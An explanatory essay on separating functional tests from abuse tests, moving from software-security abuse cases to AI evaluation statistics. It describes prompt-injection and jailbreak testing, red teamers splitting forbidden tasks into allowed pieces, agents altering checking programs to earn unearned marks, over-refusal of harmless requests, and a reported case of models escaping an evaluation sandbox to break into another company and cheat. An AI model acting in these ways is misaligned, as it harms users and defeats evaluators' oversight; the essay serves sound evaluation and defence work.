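# Functional Testing and Abuse Testing as Separate Questions in AI Model Evaluation

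## How software engineers came to test for use and for abuse separately

A functional test checks whether a computer system does what it should for its intended users. An abuse test checks whether someone who wants a harmful result can get it from the system. A bank runs a functional test when it puts a card into its new cash machine, types the right PIN and counts the notes. If the bank then hires someone to try to steal from the machine, that is an abuse test. The first result is a poor guide to the second, because a machine that gives every customer the right amount may also give cash to anyone who holds down two buttons at once.

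Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) ask whether their models work as intended and whether they can be abused, sometimes combining both questions in one set of tests or one score. Software engineers encountered the difficulty of testing for abuse first. In 1975 two computer scientists explained why protection against misuse is hard to verify with ordinary testing, and around 2000 engineers began to publish practical methods for describing misuse and looking for it.

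### Use cases and abuse cases

Engineers often describe what a program should do by writing short accounts of someone using it. According to Alexander, in *Misuse Cases Help to Elicit Non-Functional Requirements*, Ivar Jacobson introduced these accounts, called use cases, in 1992 in his work on large telecommunication systems. McDermott and Fox, in *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis* (1999), define a use case as the specification of one type of complete interaction between a system and one or more actors. An actor is a role outside the system, human or not, such as a customer, a clerk or a printer. A complete interaction is a whole transaction, such as withdrawing cash or deleting a file.

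The first illustration is a cash machine. Mary Smith puts in her card, types her PIN, asks for the balance of her checking account, reads that she has $1,329.67 and takes her card back. This is a scenario, because it describes one person on one occasion. The use case covers every customer who asks for a balance, including those who make mistakes. After a customer's third wrong PIN, the machine keeps the card and displays a message to see a teller. It also takes back a card left in the slot for 40 seconds. A tester can try each of these branches. If the machine doesn't keep the card after three wrong PINs, it has a fault.

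Checking the rule about three tries is functional testing, even though the rule exists to stop thieves, because the tester knows beforehand what the machine should do and confirms that it does so. OWASP SAMM, a scheme that software organisations use to grade their own security work, draws the same distinction. One stream of activity confirms that security controls work, with requirements such as locking a user out after six failed logins, and OWASP SAMM classes this as "part of the functional testing of the software". A separate stream covers misuse and abuse, and its example is a stock-trading application. Even if every password check works perfectly, an attacker might be able to open a trade in the morning to lock in the price, leave it open all day, and then complete it if the price has risen or cancel it if the price has dropped.

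McDermott and Fox wanted developers who were not security specialists to think about such attacks. Specialists used mathematical models of security that most developers found hard to follow, but developers were familiar with use cases. Like a use case, an abuse case describes a complete interaction between a system and one or more actors, but the interaction results in harm to the system, one of the actors or anyone else with a stake in the system.

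A cash withdrawal is complete when the transaction closes, but an abuse case is complete only when harm has happened. In McDermott and Fox's example, an attacker finds a way to make the system reveal a session key, the temporary secret that encrypts one exchange of messages. They do not call that an abuse case, since nobody has yet used the key to disclose a message or change stored data. They accept it once the story continues until somebody posts the key on a public website. This is slightly odd by their own standard, because a posted key has not disclosed a message either, and one could argue about where the harm begins. Still, the rule is useful because whoever writes the abuse case must follow the attack past the technical step to a loss that some person would recognise, and a tester who has only obtained the key knows that the rest of the attack is unproven.

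### Describing the attacker

McDermott and Fox tried the method on a laboratory they were setting up in their department at James Madison University to teach students information security over the Internet. For each exercise, a student writes an attack or a defence. An attack runs from one lab machine, the source, against another, the target. The model of ordinary use has three actors (Student, Instructor and Administrator) and eight use cases, one of which is Develop Exploit. An exploit is a program or procedure that breaks into a computer through a flaw. Since students break into lab machines as part of their coursework, a functional test would check that they can do this.

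The abuse model also has three actors and eight cases, among them Copy Another Student's Work and Tamper With Scores. In one case, an outsider reads the lab's exercises. McDermott and Fox want the harm stated in words the users would use, and in this case the harm is that the lab's users become "legally, ethically, and morally responsible" for making the intruder more capable. A student and an intruder may read the same file, so only the actor and the consequence distinguish use from abuse. This is presumably why McDermott and Fox give actors so much attention.

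They draw abuse cases on a separate diagram, with the same symbols as for use cases and a label to tell the two apart. They also create a new actor for each malicious role. A student who cheats appears as Malicious Student rather than Student, even though one person may fill both roles. They do this partly for clarity and, it seems, partly out of tact, since some customers dislike discussing insider threats.

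A use case needs only a line about each actor, but an abuse case must describe the actor's resources, skills and objectives. The lab has two kinds of outsider, who differ in all three. The Script Kiddie, a term from security slang, is an amateur who runs other people's attack tools. The Nazgul, named after Tolkien's characters, is a professional backed by an organisation.

| | Script Kiddie | Nazgul |
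|---|---|---|
| Resources | Works alone, with equipment that one person could buy, or steal from an employer | Has a budget and technical support; may rehearse on a copy of the system |
| Time | About 24 hours | Up to 90 days |
| Skills | Relies on tools and techniques that others devised | Can design operating systems and cryptographic algorithms |
| Objectives | Vandalism, theft, showing off | Espionage, terrorism, war |

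An abuse case must also address privilege, which is what a computer allows an account to do. Someone with total control of a machine can do any harm with it, so a designer learns little from an abuse case that starts there. McDermott and Fox therefore ask for the smallest abuse of privilege that would cause the harm, and then for the range above it, up to the largest abuse the designers intend to handle. For the Script Kiddie who reads the exercises, the range runs from one-time control of a single student's session to installing altered system utilities with administrator rights.

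An abuse case also covers many routes at once. The author of a use case knows how the transaction should go, but nobody knows in advance where the flaws will be, so an abuse case can be written as a tree. The lab is the root, its machines and their programs (such as the file manager and editor) are the branches, and the exercise files are the leaves. Each path from root to leaf is a different way of doing the same harm. The tree leaves out failed attempts because they harm nobody.

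Testing then becomes an attempt to refute the designers' argument that a given actor could not complete a given abuse case. The argument may hold for one actor but not for another. McDermott and Fox suggest that 40-bit encryption keys might be enough against the Script Kiddie but would not be enough against the Nazgul. To check by experiment, they would form a test team with the same skills and resources as the actor and have it attack the system. (The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, goes further and scores how difficult an attack is.) The result is only as informative as the description of the attacker. If a team fails to get in after 24 hours with borrowed tools, a designer has learned very little about whether a professional could get in on day 60.

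Some engineers draw use and misuse on the same diagram. In *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, Sindre and Opdahl add misuse cases, which are close relatives of abuse cases, to the diagram of ordinary use, in inverted colours. Their reason is that many threats work largely through a system's normal functions. In their example of an online shop, a crook floods the system, and one remedy is to block repeated registrations, which affects a function that honest customers also use. Alexander treats the joint diagram as a kind of board game. A driver wants to drive her car and a thief wants to steal it, so the driver needs a lock. The thief breaks in and shorts the ignition, so the designer adds a transmission lock or a digital code in the key, and these cost money. A joint diagram is probably better when someone must decide how much convenience to give up for protection, while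 separate diagrams make it harder to forget that the malicious actor wants something else from the system. Both approaches describe the use first, since, as Sindre and Opdahl point out, a system with no use cannot be misused.

### Two overlapping circles

A list of abuse cases gives testers something to look for, but it does not explain why testers who had run a program thousands of times kept missing the openings. *Testing for Software Security* (Thompson and Whittaker, 2002) explained this with a drawing of two overlapping circles. The left circle holds everything the software should do according to its specification, and the right circle holds everything it actually does. Where they overlap, the software behaves correctly. The rest of the left circle holds the ordinary bugs, in which the software should have done A but did B instead, or should have done A and B but did only A. Testers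 are good at finding these because they know what output to expect and notice when it is wrong or missing.

Security bugs tend to lie in the rest of the right circle, where the software does A, as it should, but also does B as a side effect. Thompson and Whittaker ask the reader to imagine a media player that plays any digital audio or video flawlessly, but does so by writing the files to temporary storage without encryption. A tester who checks the sound and the picture will pass the player every time, yet a software pirate can copy the unencrypted files. Like the revealed session key, the unencrypted copy is an opening for abuse but not yet a complete abuse case, which would continue until the pirate has taken the film.

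*Red-Team Application Security Testing* (Thompson and Chase, 2003) describes a bug in Pine 4.3, an e-mail program for Linux. In certain configurations, Pine kept the message a user was writing in a temporary file, in a directory open to everyone on the machine, so an attacker could read any user's mail while the user was writing it. Pine still sent the mail correctly. Testers had probably written and sent thousands of messages, and nobody noticed the file.

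Thompson and Whittaker's remedy is to watch what a program does to its surroundings, such as its file writes and network traffic, while checking that it works. They also recommend taking away things the program depends on. For example, Internet Explorer's Content Advisor feature blocked websites that had no content rating. They wrote a small piece of code to intercept the browser's request for one library file and report that the file was missing. The browser kept running without its filter, so the user could visit any site. A functional test of Content Advisor with the file in place would have found nothing wrong.

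Wysopal (2003), in *Learning Security QA from the Vulnerability Researchers*, borrows the two circles and calls them positive and negative testing. Positive testing checks that a feature works, and negative testing supplies input that no normal user would, such as a username of 50,000 characters, to see what breaks. He observes that many testers leave such input out of their plans because they cannot imagine anyone typing it. He recounts a dinner at a security conference in 1997, where Microsoft's security staff asked a researcher known as Hobbit how he had found flaws in CIFS, a Windows networking protocol. Hobbit had recorded the traffic between two Windows computers, repeated each transaction with slight changes and compared the packets. The idea surprised the Microsoft staff, who had the design documents and so had studied how the protocol was supposed to work rather than how it actually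 behaved.

The two kinds of testing also compete for staff. A functional tester can reasonably spend the most time on the most widely used features, since users will run into bugs there. Thompson and Chase recommend that security testers focus instead on the components most likely to contain a flaw. In Thompson and Whittaker's experience, the most vulnerable programming interfaces tend to be ones that hardly anyone uses or that remain only to support older software.

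### The negative requirement

A tester cannot empty the outer part of the right-hand circle just by running more tests. Saltzer and Schroeder explained why in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), 27 years before anyone drew the circles. They wrote about computers that many people share, such as an airline's reservation system. A reservation agent may book a seat for a passenger whose name he can supply. But the airline may not want him to print the whole passenger list, because it wants a police request for the list to go to the right level of management. A few trials give decent evidence that the agent can book a seat. Preventing him from getting the list by any route is part of what they call "a negative kind of requirement", and proving that the system meets it requires showing that every possible threat has been anticipated.

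A functional requirement specifies the output for each of a set of inputs. A negative requirement is that no input, or sequence of inputs from anybody, leads to a particular result. One successful attack shows that the negative requirement is not met, but a failed attack rules out only that attack, and there are too many possible attacks to list.

Functional testers do not try every input either. A name field of only eight letters accepts about 209 billion different entries, and no bank will try them all. Functional testers can rely on a sample because customers choose the inputs, and customers' inputs cluster. A tester who samples them well learns roughly how often customers will hit a fault. If it is once in ten million transactions, the bank may decide to live with it. An attacker, however, looks for that one transaction and, having found it, can repeat it all day. Saltzer and Schroeder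 make a closely related point in a footnote about mechanisms that guard against accidents. A designer can make the chance of bypassing such a mechanism by accident as small as he likes, but it will still have "little value in providing protection" if a user can bypass it on purpose.

Years of trouble-free service are weak evidence that a system is secure, because normal users do not try improper paths to the data and so do not notice an error that opens one. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore concluded that someone has to inspect protection software line by line, and that designers should keep it small enough to inspect. They also preferred mechanisms that refuse access unless something explicitly permits it. When such a mechanism fails, it tends to refuse a legitimate user, who complains. A mechanism that allows everything except what it recognises as forbidden tends to fail by silently allowing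 access, much as Internet Explorer did when its filter failed to load. By 1975, testers had tried to penetrate a large number of general-purpose systems, and every time they found that users could write programs to reach information they had no right to.

More than four decades later, Van Oorschot was no more hopeful in the *Epilogue* to his computer security textbook. Checking a system's outputs for given inputs establishes, at best, that it complies with known test cases. To go further, a tester would have to predict everything that an attacker might do. Functional testers try to show that a system breaks its specification, and they grow more confident in the system if they keep failing. Security testers have to do that and also try to show that their own assumptions about the adversary are false, which makes their job strictly harder. McDermott and Fox make such an assumption when they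 allow the Script Kiddie 24 hours. If real amateurs have a week, the earlier refutations no longer hold, even though the software has not changed. Van Oorschot considers how to test such assumptions an open question.

In practice, engineers have not demanded complete protection against abuse. Alexander calls neutralising all threats wishful thinking and rejects it as a requirement, though he considers partial protection worth having at a reasonable cost. McDermott and Fox deliberately leave their models incomplete and do not recommend them for systems that need high assurance. Their team can refute every abuse case on its list without knowing whether the list is long enough, so they rely on experience and conversations with users and customers to judge that.

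### The vocabulary of AI testing

AI evaluators face the same two questions, although the comparison with software holds only in part, and they use some terms of their own. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a *model* as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation. Most models today learn from data, so no programmer has written out their behaviour step by step. An AI *system* combines one or more models with other components, such as a chat interface. A *benchmark* is a standardised test on a fixed set of tasks, usually with a numerical score. A *safeguard* is any measure developers use to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, or checking who holds an account. A *refusal* is a reply in which the model declines to do what the user asked, whether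 or not the request was harmful. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block.

*Red teaming* means having people or programs play the attacker to find harmful behaviour. The term was already in use in software, where Thompson and Chase applied it to short, intense security testing by people independent of the developers. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it more broadly, so that a red team may search for a model's limitations as well as its vulnerabilities and potential for misuse. A red-team report on an AI model can therefore contain functional faults alongside successful attacks.

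## Working out which question a test answers

The name of an AI test is often a poor guide to the question it answers. A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes a test of Mythos 5.1 as a coding agent, a model that can run commands as well as reply. Half of the 122 requests were malicious, such as a request for malware, and half were legitimate, such as a request to analyse the results of an authorised break-in test. Anthropic ran each request ten times, using the same tools for all of them. The model refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the legitimate ones. Refusing was correct only for the malicious requests, so knowing that the model "often refuses" would not be enough to judge how well it did.

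### Four checks

A reader can usually tell which question a test answers by checking who is using the model, which outcome the tester hopes for, whether the safeguards are on, and what kind of claim the result can support.

The user is whoever chooses the words that reach the model, which can be two people at once. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides an instruction in something the model will read. For example, the attacker might hide it in an email, and an honest user might then ask the model to summarize the inbox. A test of this scenario is an abuse test because the attacker wrote the email. Test designers can also mistake an ordinary user for an attacker. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) inspected 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier jailbreak study. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They found that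 a helpful answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activities.

The tester hopes for the outcome that would count in favour of releasing the model. In a functional test, that outcome is success, and the tester works towards it. In an abuse test, the tester works hard to get a harmful result but hopes to fail. Before an abuse test, somebody must decide which results are harmful. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) recommends that a system's stakeholders state at the outset what they "absolutely cannot allow it to do", as well as what they want from it.

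Safeguards come in layers, so it is not enough to report that they were "on" during a test. Anthropic has a "helpful-only" version of the model with no safeguards. The finished model has learned to refuse some requests. The public website, claude.ai, adds written instructions called a system prompt, and separate programs called classifiers can block a request or pass it to an older model. The finished model gave harmless replies to clearly harmful requests 94.67% of the time without a system prompt and 99.53% with the one from claude.ai.

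Safeguards sometimes change which model is being tested. In one prompt injection test of Fable 5.1, 9.26% of the attempts succeeded, but the classifiers had sent 95% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 itself answered 369 requests, and none of those attacks worked. The 9.26% therefore describes Anthropic's whole system of models and classifiers and is almost no evidence about Fable 5.1 alone.

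A result may support a claim about a rate (about 2% of such requests go wrong), an example (someone with these means managed it once) or a ceiling (even with its refusals removed, the model got no further than this). Chouldechova and colleagues point out that much red teaming looks only for an example. One working jailbreak is enough for that, but it can't be used to estimate how often jailbreaks work.

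### Five kinds of test

Most tests of AI models fall into one of five kinds. The first three in the table address the functional question, and the last two address the abuse question.

| Kind of test | Who is using the model | Outcome the tester hopes for | Safeguards | Claim the result can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | An intended user with a task | The model does the task well | On, as users will meet them | How often the model succeeds at tasks like these |
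| Over-refusal | An intended user whose harmless request touches a sensitive subject | The model helps | On | How often the safeguards turn away legitimate users |
| Harm with no attacker | An intended user, perhaps a vulnerable one | The model helps without doing damage | On | How often ordinary use goes wrong |
| Dangerous capability | A tester standing in for an abuser who has got past the safeguards | The model fails, despite the tester's best efforts | Off | How much harmful work the model can do |
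| Resistance to attack | Someone trying to get a harmful result | The attack fails | On | That an attack works, or that attackers with stated means and tries found none |

Published tests do not always match the table. For each test, Anthropic chooses between Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, and Mythos 5.1, which has fewer safeguards and is limited to vetted customers. The company reports that Mythos 5.1 leads on most of its life-science benchmarks. A biologist who picks Fable 5.1 because of those scores may find that its classifiers block some of their work.

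Over-refusal needs its own row because a safeguard can improve one result while making another worse. The claude.ai system prompt cut the share of harmful replies, but it also slightly raised the refusal rate on benign requests, from zero to 0.34%.

Harm with no attacker is easy to overlook. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes an example from conversations about disordered eating. Opus 5 calculated calorie totals and body mass index more often than earlier models did while persuading people that they were eating dangerously little. Experts on eating disorders advise against drawing attention to such numbers. Nobody had attacked the model, and it rightly argued for eating more. The figures were a side effect, like the unencrypted copy that Thompson and Whittaker's media player left behind while playing the film perfectly.

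Other writers sort tests differently. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) groups them by the property they measure and the method they use. *Evaluated Properties*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, separates what a model can do from what it tends to do. This division is useful, but it puts a chemistry exam for a tutoring product in the same class as a test of weapons chemistry.

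### A functional test that serves the abuse question

The chemistry exam and the weapons test do have the same form. In both, the tester sets a task, supplies the tools and scores the work. One of the basic questions in *AI Safety Evaluations*, a guide from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is whether the model can perform a specific task, "whether desirable or undesirable".

Anthropic's test of influence campaigns shows how closely an abuse test can resemble a functional test. The testers gave the model tools for opening accounts, posting and tracking results on simulated social media platforms, and told it to run a campaign lasting several weeks. In one scenario, the goal was to depress turnout for a candidate. The simulation banned accounts and limited posting, as real platforms do. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 ran each scenario eight times at the hardest level,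 with median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32. If the campaign had promoted vaccination instead of voter suppression, the same test would have measured how well a marketing agent does its job, and a high score would have been desirable.

Anthropic would have learned little about the model's skill by testing it with the safeguards on. The fully trained versions refused the task, and a refusal looks the same whether or not the model could have done the work. Abusers may find a way past the refusals, so the tester wants to know what the model could do for them if they did.

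The tests also differ in elicitation, the effort a tester makes to get the model's best performance. According to CeSIA, ordinary capability tests use the elicitation that people will use in practice, while dangerous-capability tests aim for an upper bound. If customers type one hurried sentence to a coding assistant, testing it after three weeks of tuning prompts would overstate how well it works for them. The same three weeks are prudent in a dangerous-capability test because an abuser might spend them. Even that effort doesn't establish a true upper bound, since someone else may still get better performance from the model.

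A high score also leaves the abuse question partly open. CSET distinguishes "is the model capable?" from "is the model useful?", meaning useful to a malicious actor. Anthropic's test used simulated users as targets, so it could not measure whether real people would trust the fake accounts or change their minds. The scores were also close to the maximum. The company therefore called the result inconclusive for its higher risk threshold. The test showed that the model could complete the task but did not show harm, which an abuse case also requires.

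### One success rate, two readings

The five kinds of test often produce a percentage of correct replies, but what that percentage means depends on who is using the model. If a model behaves correctly 99% of the time, a customer with one request has a 1% chance of a bad reply and will probably be satisfied. An attacker needs only one bad reply and can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a probability of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once.

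Repetition also causes problems for a user who needs the model to work every time. A model that completes a task 80% of the time completes it five times in a row with probability 0.8^5, or about 33%. In *τ-bench*, a benchmark for customer-service agents, Yao and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring this with pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. Programmers already used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which suits work where a person can check the results and keep a good one.

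| Correct on one try | Correct five times in a row | Attacker succeeds at least once in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 95% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 10% |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 1% |

To keep an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries to 5%, a developer needs a failure rate of about one in 2,000. A rate of about one in 100 is enough for a user who wants five successes in a row 95% of the time.

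Researchers have confused such numbers in published work. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison in which one jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of prompts and another on 31%. The first method got 392 replies per prompt and succeeded if any of them was harmful, while the second got only one. A prompt with a 1% chance of a harmful reply will produce at least one in 392 tries 98% of the time, so the comparison could not show which method was better. They also put the 160 prompts, with no jailbreak applied, to an older open model 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies vary more. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the prompts, against 88% for the best purpose-built jailbreak in the earlier study. Both figures include harmless questions like the one about dating apps, so neither is a good estimate of danger, but repeating the unaltered prompts evidently worked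 almost as well as the best jailbreak.

### When attempts are not independent

The arithmetic above assumes that every attempt is equally likely to succeed and that no attempt affects another, though neither assumption is quite true in practice.

Repeated attempts change the success rate less when tasks differ in difficulty. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent with a 90% chance of success on half its tasks and a 10% chance on the rest, so it succeeds half the time on one try. If every task had a 50% chance, the agent would succeed at least once in two tries 75% of the time. With the mixed tasks, it does so only 59% of the time, because most of the tasks it fails on the first try are hard. The mixture also raises the chance of two successes in a row from 25% to 41%, which helps a user who needs both. If the task alone decided the outcome, both rates would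 equal the single-try rate and repetition would make no difference. This happened on one group of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical work, where GPT-6 Astra's rate for at least one success in three attempts equalled its rate for three out of three.

Real results lie between the extremes. In the table below, the coding agent is Huang's, which was tested on 500 programming tasks. The results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, are on τ-bench's retail tasks and come from *Beyond pass@1* (2026). The figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older Claude model, come from the news site The Decoder's article *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The last row shows the Anthropic test in which Opus 4.8 answered most of the requests.

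| What the tester counted | One try | Repeated tries | Prediction from equal, independent tries | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent solves the task | 59.7% | At least once in 4 | 97% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o serves the customer correctly | 61% | All 8 | 2% | 25% |
| Prompt injection works on Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | At least once in 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Prompt injection works on Fable 5.1 and its fallback | 9.26% | At least once in 200 | Almost 100% | 78% (31 of 40 scenarios) |

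*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the gap for tests that allow repeated attempts and need only one success. The study used 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts. The same formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, fitted each problem and each prompt separately, where p is the chance of solving the problem or defeating the safeguards in one attempt and k is the number of attempts. The average across items rose more slowly because p was so small for a few of them that thousands of attempts could pass without a success. Llama 3 8B, a small model, was an exception. Every harmful prompt eventually worked on it, so no highly resistant prompts slowed its average.

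A low average failure rate gives a developer only limited reassurance, because an attacker may not need any particular prompt to work. A 1% failure rate could mean that every request fails one time in 100, or that one request in 100 fails every time. In the first case, an attacker who repeats any request 100 times has about a 63% chance of causing at least one failure. In the second, repeating a randomly chosen request will usually cause none, but trying 100 different random requests gives him about the same 63% chance.

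Attackers also learn from failure. Anthropic uses an automated attacker that gets 400 calls to the model, sees which ones the safeguards blocked, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Its later attempts should be better than its early ones, so a calculation based on the early ones would make the model look safer than it is. Repetition can also help the defender, because it makes detection more likely and attackers may lose their accounts before they succeed.

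A model that fails on average once in a million requests can be expected to fail about a thousand times in a billion, whether or not the failures are independent. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can look safe in a small trial and still give out dangerous information at that scale.

### Where the comparison with software gives way

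The bank in the earlier example could write down what its cash machine should do after a third wrong PIN, but nobody can write a comparable specification for a model that answers questions about tax, poetry and chest pain. Thompson and Whittaker's left-hand circle, which holds everything the software should do, therefore has no clear boundary, which makes unwanted extras in the right-hand circle harder to recognise. Chouldechova and colleagues complain that studies of jailbreaks seldom define undesirable behaviour. Testers instead write the specification in pieces, as separate scoring guides. When Anthropic revised its test of conversations about influence operations, it began to grade partial help as harmful even if the model did not complete the request, so a conversation that passed under one guide could fail under another.

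Harmful and useful help often require the same skill, a property known as dual use. An engineer could remove the flaw in the Pine e-mail program without making the program any worse at sending mail. But a developer who trained a model not to find flaws in other people's software would also take that skill away from the people who defend that software. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Musheno notes that AI systems in a US government competition found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. Anthropic addresses this by offering the same model under two names and relaxing some of the safeguards for customers it has vetted, so whether a reply counts as useful help or a failure can depend on who receives it.

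An abuser doesn't have to break anything, either. CSIS points out that a model can be dangerous by doing what a malicious user asks. It can even follow its developer's rules the whole time. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. In ten sessions, its testers split a forbidden task into smaller requests that Anthropic's policy allowed. They never got a working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four of those sessions they got one by also using a weaker model, even though none of the replies in the transcripts was faulty.

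Finally, a model's outputs vary between runs. A tester who finds that holding down two buttons empties the cash machine can show an engineer the next morning. A jailbreak may work once in 50 tries, so the engineer may see nothing, and a useless repair may appear to have fixed it. Averages can hide this variation. When Chouldechova and colleagues raised the randomness setting of a Llama model, the success rate on one try stayed near 20% over most of the range, but the rate for at least one success in 49 tries rose because more prompts had gone from almost no chance of success to a slight one.

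### Whether the distinction survives

These difficulties arguably leave the distinction itself intact. Software engineers had already met milder versions of them. In McDermott and Fox's teaching lab, use and abuse differed only in the actor and the consequence, and both differences remain when the specification is vague and the replies vary. Majumdar and colleagues build red teaming around a similar pair of questions, whether a system works for people's interests and whether it could work against them. The arithmetic of repeated attempts also supports the distinction, because it needs only a failure rate and a decision about whether one failure or one success is enough, and the customer and the attacker decide differently.

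The argument against separating the two categories is that they overlap when a tester grades a real conversation. CeSIA concedes that its own categories often overlap in practice. Asked to research how abusers groom children, Claude Opus 5 treated the request as well meant and gave a detailed account aimed at prevention, though it refused when bad intent became apparent later in the conversation. Anthropic thought the first reply should have been more cautious. The model has only the text to go on, and a parent or an abuser could have typed the same opening request, so that reply belongs to both questions. One person can also belong to both groups. Someone in despair who asks about ways to self-harm wants a harmful result and is also among the users the developer most needs to serve well.

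These objections are strong against labeling each reply, or each person, as use or abuse. They are weaker against sorting tests that way, because a tester can grade one reply twice, once for the parent and once for the abuser, and report two results.

A test is harder to classify when running it causes the harm. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to CSIS, they obtained information there that helped them cheat on the evaluation. The test was meant to measure what the models could do in an attacker's hands, but no attacker was involved in the break-in. An evaluator who had filled in only the dangerous-capability row for that test would have left out the risk of running it.

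## Testing ordinary use: whether the model does the job and what else it does

Suppose a travel insurer wants a model to handle the first stage of a claim. The model will read the customer's account and attachments, work out which documents are missing, and write to ask for them. A functional test starts with a written description of that job. The description covers who the customers are, what the model can consult, what counts as finished work, and what the model must not do, such as promise payment. An insurer that doesn't write one will probably test whatever is easy to mark, perhaps with a multiple-choice exam on insurance law, which a model can pass even if it writes bad letters.

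The tasks should come from real use. The insurer could draw 1,000 of last year's claims at random, which would include claims with blurred receipts or photos of the wrong suitcase. Staff who choose claims by hand tend to pick clear ones. If deaths abroad are rare but matter a great deal, the insurer can draw extra ones and give each less weight in the overall rate. Private tasks are better than public ones, because a model may have seen public tasks and their answers in training. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026), a test of coding agents, uses private code licensed from other businesses. Its tasks are problems those businesses' engineers work on, such as getting bills right.

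The evaluator then sets the scoring rule before anyone has seen an answer. A letter might count as correct if it requests every missing document and nothing the customer has already sent. Anyone who sets the rule afterwards will be tempted to forgive the faults of the model they hoped to buy. Two people should mark some of the same letters separately, and if they often disagree, the rule is too vague. If another model does the marking, the evaluator should compare its marks with those of the two people.

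A scoring rule also has to be hard to cheat. Agents sometimes earn marks without doing the task, for instance by altering the program that checks their work. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, argue that designers should secure their benchmarks against this from the start. They identified eight recurring flaws from past incidents and built BenchJack, a program that uses coding agents to look for ways to cheat. A careful functional test therefore includes a small abuse test of its own scoring rule.

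Faulty benchmarks seem to be common. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, verified one benchmark in a batch it reviewed, found three flawed, and lacked the information to judge four others (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

Finally, because a model's replies vary, the evaluator runs each task several times.

### How far to trust 87%

Say the model gets 870 of the 1,000 claims right, or 87%. A different 1,000 claims would have given a slightly different figure. The standard error measures how much such figures vary by chance:

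standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share correct and n is the number of tasks. The insurer's standard error is √(0.87 × 0.13 / 1,000) = 0.0106, or about 1.1 percentage points. In about 95% of samples, the share correct falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so the insurer can report 87%, plus or minus about 2 points. With only 100 claims, the margin would be nearly 7 points. Because n is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

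The margin accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled. It doesn't account for a scoring rule that measures the wrong thing, or for an airline collapse in March that leads to claims unlike last year's. The formula also fails when a model makes no mistakes in the test, because it then gives a margin of zero. Evaluators need other methods to bound the rate of rare events.

The margin of error on a success rate depends on whether n, the sample size, counts runs or tasks. Specific Labs tested eight configurations of models and tools on ten tasks, and each configuration tried each task eight times, for a total of 640 runs. Fable 5.1 solved 38.8%, or 31 of 80 runs. With n = 80, the margin is about 11 points. But if each task always came out the same way, seven of the eight attempts would add no information, and with n = 10 the margin would be about 30 points. The right figure lies somewhere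 between. Repeats show how consistent a model is on the tasks tested, but it takes new tasks to show how it handles the rest of the job. A simple precaution is to average the repeats of each task and treat the task as one observation.

Buyers usually want to compare models. Suppose a rival model gets 850 of the claims right. If each model had faced its own sample, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.06² + 1.13²), or about 1.55 points. The 2-point lead would have a margin of 3 points and might be luck. But both models worked on the same 1,000 claims, and a claim that both got right, or both got wrong, does not help to separate them. Let b be the number of claims that only the leading model got right, and c the number that only its rival got right. Then:

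standard error of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

This is a paired comparison, and the margin depends on how often the models disagree.

| | Models fail on similar claims | Models fail on different claims |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 820 | 750 |
| Only the leader right | 50 | 120 |
| Only the rival right | 30 | 100 |
| Both wrong | 100 | 30 |
| Lead, with 95% margin | 2 points ± 1.7 | 2 points ± 2.9 |

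Scores of 87% and 85% give the insurer fair evidence that the leading model is better at this work only if the two models fail on similar claims. A reader who has only the percentages cannot tell whether the models did, which is a good reason to publish results task by task.

### Harmless requests that the model refuses

Some of the insurer's customers were stabbed on holiday, lost a bag of prescription opioids, or flew home because a brother had killed himself. If the model refuses to write to them, the evaluator should mark the refusal wrong like any other bad letter, even if it looks cautious, because it leaves the claim unprocessed and protects no one. A random sample of 1,000 claims might contain only a dozen such cases, too few to support firm conclusions, so evaluators also use sets of prompts written to test for these refusals.

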